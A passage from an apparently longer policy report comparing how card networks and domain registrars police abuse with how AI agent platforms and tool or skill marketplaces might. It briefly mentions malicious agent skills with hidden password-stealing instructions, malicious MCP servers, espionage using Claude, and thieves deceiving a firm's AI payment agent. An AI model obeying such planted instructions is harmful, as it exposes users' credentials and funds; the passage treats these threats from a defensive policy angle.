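The third row is probably the most important. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier study of a large online pharmacy in which card networks delivered over 95% of the revenue. A seller of fake Viagra can't avoid the networks without losing most of its customers. But the group that used Claude for espionage wanted information, not customers, and needed no hosted platform. Platforms would therefore do badly against spies on Kraakman's test of whether a gatekeeper can reliably stop misconduct despite the alternatives open to wrongdoers, although card networks do well on it against counterfeiters.

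Licensing affects how much pressure a regulator can apply. A bank that loses its licence or its Visa membership loses much of its business, so it has a strong reason to obey. An agent platform needs no permission to operate, so a regulator could threaten it only with fines or a court order. Lawmakers could require licences, but this would raise costs for small platforms and give customers another reason to host their own agents.

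Test skills and sandboxes are roughly equivalent to test purchases when an extension is malicious. But when an employee misuses a legitimate agent, investigators have no malicious product to test.

Extension marketplaces could copy the shared lists more easily. If ClawHub and its rivals shared the names of authors they had banned, the twelve accounts behind over a thousand malicious skills could not have moved to another marketplace under the same names. The marketplaces would also have to check identities and offer a better appeals process than the card networks do, since thieves sometimes take over an honest author's account. Visa uses a separate code for identity theft on its list to warn banks about an application without penalising the person whose name the thief used.

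Money held back is harder to copy, because authors who give their skills away earn nothing that a marketplace could hold back.

### When an agent pays

Card controls apply directly once an agent spends money. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, with support from more than 60 companies, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. AP2 records the user's permission in "mandates", digital documents with cryptographic signatures that reveal any later change.

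In the first version of AP2, the process depends on whether the user is there to approve the purchase. Suppose the bookkeeper asks an agent to order copper pipe fittings. If she is at her desk, the agent fills a shopping cart and the merchant signs a document listing the goods and the price. She checks it on her own device and signs it too. If she is away, she signs a different mandate beforehand, which might allow the agent to buy 20 fittings for no more than $60 by Friday. The merchant can ask her to confirm if it isn't sure an order fits her instructions.

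A third mandate goes to the card network and the bank that issued the card. It records that an agent was involved and whether the user was present, so the bank can look more closely at purchases made without the user present. A separate wallet service holds the card details, so the shopping agent doesn't need to see them.

AP2 provides evidence for a dispute but leaves the existing card rules to decide who pays. The result depends on what went wrong:

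- **The goods never arrive.** The merchant bears the chargeback, or its acquiring bank does if the merchant has disappeared.
- **A thief uses the card.** American law limits a credit card holder's loss to $50. For online purchases, the merchant usually bears the rest, unless the issuing bank verified the cardholder during the sale, in which case that bank usually does.
- **The agent buys the wrong fittings within its limits.** The firm gave permission, so it will probably have to pay unless the merchant accepts a return.
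- **The agent exceeds its limits.** The mandate supports the firm's case, but the law is less clear. A charge isn't "unauthorised" if whoever made it had apparent authority to use the card, and a merchant might argue that the firm gave its agent that authority.

None of these rules automatically makes the agent platform pay, even if its software caused the mistake. The firm would have to rely on its contract with the platform, which may make the firm responsible for everything the agent does.

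Merchants could still put pressure on platforms. When customers dispute purchases made by a platform's agents, those disputes count towards the merchant's Visa ratio. If one platform's agents caused many disputes, a merchant with a ratio of 1.4% would have good reason to refuse them before the ratio reached 1.5%. The platform would then have to fix its agents or lose access to shops, even without a new law. But a merchant might also refuse all agents, or only those of small platforms it didn't recognise.

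A signed mandate doesn't help if the bookkeeper approves an invoice on which a thief has changed the bank details. The signature would prove that she approved the payment, but not that she knew who would receive it.

Many firms also pay their suppliers by bank transfer, which has no chargeback. Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to reimburse most victims tricked into sending such transfers, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. The scheme covers very small businesses, so it could protect an eight-person plumbing firm if a thief deceived its bookkeeper. It is less clear whether the scheme would protect the firm if the thief deceived only its AI agent.

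## What do domain registrars show?

Online sellers of counterfeit drugs needed web addresses as well as bank accounts. Registrars, the companies that sell domain names such as example.com, therefore came under pressure to police their customers too. The domain name system resembles a tool registry because people use both to find something that another company stores. But registrars work within a chain of contracts that tool registries don't have.

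### From ICANN to the owner of a name

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit, sets the rules for generic endings such as .com and .shop. For each ending, it contracts with one registry, which keeps the master list of names under that ending. Verisign, for example, runs .com. ICANN also accredits registrars, which sell names to the public directly or through resellers. According to *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a company that wants accreditation must show that it has enough money, technical ability and business expertise.

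ICANN has no contract with a plumbing firm that buys a domain name, so it can only influence the firm through the registrar. If a registrar breaks its contract and doesn't fix the problem after a formal notice, ICANN can suspend or end its accreditation, which stops it from selling generic domain names.

Registries for country endings such as .cn and .de, however, have no contract with ICANN about abuse, so they follow national law and their own policies.

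### What suspending a name does

When a customer types the plumbing firm's web address, software has to find the numerical address of the server that holds the site. It starts with the root, a directory of every ending, such as .com. The root directs it to the .com registry's servers. Those direct it to the servers responsible for the firm's name, which supply the numerical address.

A registrar suspends a domain name by giving it a status called "clientHold". The registry then stops publishing the name, so new lookups fail. The website's files stay on the server, and the owner can attach another name to them within minutes. Only the hosting company can delete the files.

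Suspension is also imprecise. A registrar can't remove a single page, so suspending a firm's domain name takes down its whole website, its email and every subdomain (an address such as shop.example.com). ICANN's *Advisory*, a guide to its contracts, gives the example of a phishing page on one franchisee's part of a car dealer's three-year-old site. The registrar should ask the dealer to remove the page, because suspending the name would cut off all the other franchisees. But if someone registered a name five days ago and uses it only for a fake bank login, the registrar should suspend it.

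### The 2024 contract amendments

Before April 2024, registrars had to investigate reports of abuse, but their contracts didn't clearly oblige them to stop it. Contract amendments that took effect that month require action against "DNS abuse", which covers malware, networks of infected computers, phishing, the redirection of users to fraudulent sites, and spam that delivers any of these. Registries approved the amendments with 80% of their votes, and registrars with 94%, according to ICANN GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for the committee through which governments advise ICANN.

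A registrar with "actionable evidence" that someone is using a domain name for DNS abuse must promptly take reasonable steps to stop or disrupt the abuse. Evidence is actionable if it lets the registrar reasonably judge whether the abuse is happening. For phishing, a screenshot and the page's full address are often enough. If a report is incomplete, the registrar must still investigate, using information it can easily get, such as the customer's account activity.

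A registry has the slightly different duty of either passing the evidence to the registrar or acting itself. Acting directly may work better when an attack uses names from many registrars.

Registrars must publish an email address or form that people can use to report abuse without logging in. They must also send a receipt naming the registrar, the domain and the date, so that a victim can later prove they reported the abuse.

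ICANN sets no fixed deadline for registrars to act. In its examples, they act within two or three business days, but ICANN judges each case by the likely harm and the risk of hurting innocent users.

### How much ICANN has enforced

In the first two years, ICANN opened nearly 530 investigations under the new duties and resolved more than 480, according to *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, a summary of ICANN's figures by the registrar NiceNIC. The investigations contributed to action against more than 25,000 abusive names. For comparison, Nosyk and colleagues cite a count for the year to April 2023 of 725,000 blocklisted names that criminals had deliberately registered. Registrars also suspend many names without an ICANN investigation, so ICANN's figures don't measure the total effect of the amendments.

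Formal penalties are much rarer. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026) counts 463 investigations and four breach notices up to 5 December 2025. In January 2026, ICANN issued a notice to MainReg, a fast-growing Bulgarian registrar. *Half of registrar's domains are abusive, ICANN says* (Murphy, 2026) reported that more than half of MainReg's names appeared to be abusive. ICANN does withdraw accreditation, but it seems to do so more readily over money than over abuse. In April 2026, it sent termination notices to eleven registrars, whose breaches mainly concerned unpaid fees, according to its *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026).

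ICANN (2026) closed about 14,000 abuse complaints between July 2025 and June 2026 and judged 97% of them invalid. May was unusual, with 6,000 invalid complaints, but the invalid share was still about 95% in the other months. At this stage, ICANN checks only whether a complaint falls within its contracts, so an invalid complaint may still describe a real attack. In July 2026, ICANN (2026) recorded another 750 complaints about DNS and other abuse.

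Domain abuse remains a large problem. In *Submission of Interisle research report*, a June 2026 letter to ICANN, Rose and Aaron (2026) reported that security companies had already blocklisted 10% of all generic domain names registered in 2025. The letter comes from a consultancy, and blocklists can contain mistakes, but even if only half of those names were malicious, that would be one new name in twenty.

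ICANN is considering a less passive approach. Under its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), it would use a ranking of abuse indicators to select companies for review, then check whether they improved over the next two quarters. Its board has rejected stronger versions of this idea, including a 30-day deadline for companies to bring abuse below a set threshold, and reports naming the registrars with the most abuse.

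### Checking who registers a name

The EU's NIS2 directive differs from ICANN's amendments in that Article 28 requires registries and registrars to keep accurate data on each domain's holder, including their name, email address and phone number, and to publish their procedures for verifying it. Under the directive's introductory text, they should verify at least one means of contact. They must also answer lawful, justified requests for the data within 72 hours. These duties cover country endings as well as generic ones, but they don't require anyone to suspend a phishing site.

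ICANN's contracts require registrars to verify contact details within 15 days of registration. A phishing campaign can be over by then, and governments want ICANN to reconsider the period. *Attacking DNS Abuse*, an opinion article on CircleID, argues that European rules now go further than ICANN's contracts and that ICANN should apply the same standards worldwide.

A working email address doesn't prove who someone is. Criminals can use disposable addresses and temporary phone numbers, so contact checks do more to hinder them than to identify them.

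### Where the spammers went

*On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) measured how spammers reacted to two crackdowns. The first was in China, where a .cn name cost one yuan (about 15 US cents) and required little paperwork for much of 2007 and 2008. On 14 December 2009, China's registry began requiring paper documents and restricting registrations by individuals. The lowest price rose to about $10.

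The researchers combined three collections of spam from November 2009 to March 2010 and looked up the registration dates of 1,000 randomly chosen domains advertised in the spam. New .cn registrations almost stopped within days. Spammers moved to Russia's .ru, which they had rarely used before, and by mid-January they were registering as many .ru names as they had once registered in .cn.

Spammers kept using old .cn names in their emails for about six weeks, probably because they had stockpiled them. Then they switched to .ru within a week. Total spam volume didn't change, so r in the earlier formula was close to 1. eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules* reports that another security company, M86 Security, saw the same move.

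The second crackdown targeted individual domain names. In September 2010 eNom, a registrar with over 8% of the world market, agreed to have a company called LegitScript help it identify illegal online pharmacies. Liu and colleagues had a list of 14,286 .com names that spammers had used to advertise pharmacies, 1,223 of them registered through eNom.

| What happened to the eNom names | Number | Share |
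|---|---|---|
| eNom suspended them | 825 | 67% |
| They stayed active | 190 | 16% |
| They moved to another registrar | 151 | 12% |
| They disappeared from the .com list | 57 | 5% |

Suspension cost the pharmacies more than China's rules had, because they lost names they had already paid for. But eNom's 825 suspensions covered only 6% of the pharmacy names in the study. The agreement's effect was even smaller than that, since 47% of the names at other registrars also disappeared before they were due to expire. One pharmacy program moved 100 names from eNom to another registrar in three days, apparently to save them.

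Many suspensions probably came too late as well. The spam had advertised these names in September and October, and eNom suspended most of them on 22 December. An earlier study of one spam network found that the network used each name for less than six days on average. A spammer who expects to discard a name within a week loses little if a registrar suspends it after three months.

Liu and colleagues concluded that action by one registry or registrar would probably be ineffective, and that ICANN would have to impose stricter registration rules everywhere. ICANN could do this for generic domain endings, but not for the country endings .cn and .ru.

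### What attracts criminals to a registrar

ICANN funded the INFERMAL study of why criminals prefer some registrars to others, according to ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025). Nosyk and colleagues began with 534,000 web addresses that three phishing blocklists had reported between August 2023 and January 2024. They removed hacked sites and other legitimate names, which left 14,474 names that criminals had apparently registered for phishing, through 31 registrars.

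They also tested what registrars let customers do. For example, they tried to put facebook-login-page in their shopping cart. Only two registrars blocked names that used well-known brands. A third automatically recommended the name for "a secure and official login page for Facebook users."

The researchers then used regression to estimate how each feature relates to the number of malicious names when the other measured features stay the same. Each observation paired a registrar with a domain ending, such as one registrar's sales of .com names. The coefficient for discounts was 0.40, so a pair with a discount one dollar larger would be expected to have about 49% more malicious names than an otherwise similar pair (e^0.40 ≈ 1.49).

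| Feature | Difference in malicious names |
|---|---|
| Software can create accounts or register names automatically | +401% |
| Free web hosting | +88% |
| Each extra dollar of discount | +49% |
| Registrar accepts cryptocurrency | +30% |
| Each dollar off the registration price | +7% |
| Restrictions on who can register | −63% |
| Email or phone checks before purchase | −70% |
| Free security certificates | −81% |

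These are associations and may not be causal. Criminals also like free certificates (the last row), for example, so offering them is unlikely to drive criminals away. The model's 14 features also don't include a registrar's size. A large registrar is more likely to offer automated registration, and it will have more malicious names simply because it has more customers.

A second model partly addresses this by comparing malicious names with about 15,400 legitimate ones. Only discounts and restrictions clearly distinguished the two groups, and the effects were much smaller. Each dollar of discount raised the odds that a name was malicious by 1.3%, while restrictions lowered them by 19%. The 401% figure is therefore weak evidence that banning automated registration would prevent most phishing.

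The speed of suspension hardly mattered in either model. Phishing domains lasted about an hour on average after they appeared on a blocklist, whether or not the researchers had reported them to the registrar. Nosyk and colleagues suggest that even a short attack can collect enough passwords to pay for a cheap domain. However, their method kept only domains that someone took down within a month, so it could have missed criminals who choose a registrar because it never acts.

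ICANN is working on a related rule that would require a registrar that finds an abusive domain name to check the same customer's other names. A working group aims to publish its first report on the rule by February 2027. ICANN has postponed work on a second rule, which would limit new customers' access to automated registration.

ClawHub could use both ideas. When it confirms one skill is malicious, it could check everything else from that account, which might have exposed the author with 677 malicious skills sooner. Limits on automated sign-ups might also have slowed the flood at RubyGems. Charging to publish would be less useful, because most hobbyists wouldn't pay to give a skill away.

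### How far the duty should reach

The 2024 amendments exclude most disputes over website content. According to ICANN's *2024 Global Amendments to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement*, registries and registrars proposed this limit before negotiations began, and ICANN agreed.

There are good arguments for the limit. A registrar can often recognise a fake bank login from a screenshot, but deciding whether an article is defamatory may require witnesses and knowledge of local law. A registrar can also only suspend a whole domain, so acting against one newspaper article would take down every other article and the staff's email.

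The civil-liberties objection is that informal agreements can bypass the courts. Under an arrangement with eNom, the private company LegitScript identified pharmacies that it believed broke American law, and eNom suspended their domain names. Most of the pharmacies were probably illegal, but an honest one could have lost its business without a hearing, as WikiLeaks lost its payment services. CircleID's *Looking Ahead* warns that EU financial laws increasingly use domain suspension as a penalty, and calls for human-rights safeguards in ICANN's next policy.

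A reliable way to appeal would help protect owners whose domain names a registrar or registry suspends by mistake. The NetBeacon Institute, which works on DNS abuse, has proposed one, but ICANN didn't choose it for immediate work. The group drafting the rule on linked names tentatively thinks existing procedures provide some protection, though it hasn't yet assessed the rule's effect on owners.

Supporters of wider duties reply that fraud can ruin a victim without fitting ICANN's definition of DNS abuse. A site that persuades someone to invest in a fake cryptocurrency may involve no malware or stolen password. In January 2026, ICANN accused a registrar of failing to investigate reports about nearly 20,000 domain names allegedly linked to such fraud. The older duty to investigate covered those reports, but the new duty to stop DNS abuse did not. Governments also want rules on abuse through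 subdomains, and they want more monitoring before anyone complains.

A compromise would let registrars act on their own when the evidence is clear and the harm is urgent, and require a decision by a court or public authority in other cases. Extension marketplaces could follow the same rule. They could immediately remove a skill with hidden instructions to steal passwords, which resembles phishing, but would need to treat a skill that gives controversial medical advice more carefully.

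### What tool registries could copy

Domain names depend on a single root. If Verisign stops publishing a .com name, its owner can't get around this by switching registrars, because every registrar sells .com names from the same list. But a server deleted from the official MCP Registry can still be listed in other catalogues, and users can install it directly.

The root also lets ICANN bind companies that compete with one another. A business that wants to sell .com names has to accept ICANN's rules, whereas anyone can start a tool registry without permission. A government could license tool registries in its own country, but many of the largest are Chinese.

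| Feature | Could tool registries or marketplaces copy it? |
|---|---|
| Public abuse contact and receipt | Yes, at little cost |
| Evidence standard | Yes; a report could include the tool's version, the harmful text and what it did |
| Duty to act promptly | Yes, for listings they control |
| Checks on an author's other tools | Yes, but authors can open new accounts |
| Contact verification | Yes, though it doesn't prove identity |
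| Accreditation | Only if a law or the major agent platforms require it |
| One removal that works everywhere | No |

ICANN avoids fixed deadlines because suspending a domain name can cut off a legitimate business. A skill marketplace can instead hide one version of one skill, which does far less damage, so a law could reasonably give it a day to act on confirmed malware.

Large agent platforms could partly make up for the missing root. If the leading platforms accepted tools only from accredited registries, tool authors would have a strong reason to use those registries, and the registries would have a strong reason to keep their accreditation. But the platforms would then decide which registries succeed, and self-hosted agents could still use tools from other sources.

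Registrars themselves can stop some harmful tools. An agent usually reaches a remote MCP server through a domain name, so the registrar can suspend that name if someone uses the server to spread malware. Suspension would also cut off agents that had already connected, while removing the server's listing would not. Suspension wouldn't affect a skill saved on the user's computer, and the server's owner could register a new name, although existing users would need the new address.

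Registrars face a harder problem when servers share a domain, as the 56 Smithery servers that Sohail reached did. Suspending the domain to stop one malicious server would also disconnect the other 55, so the registrar would have to ask Smithery to remove that server instead.
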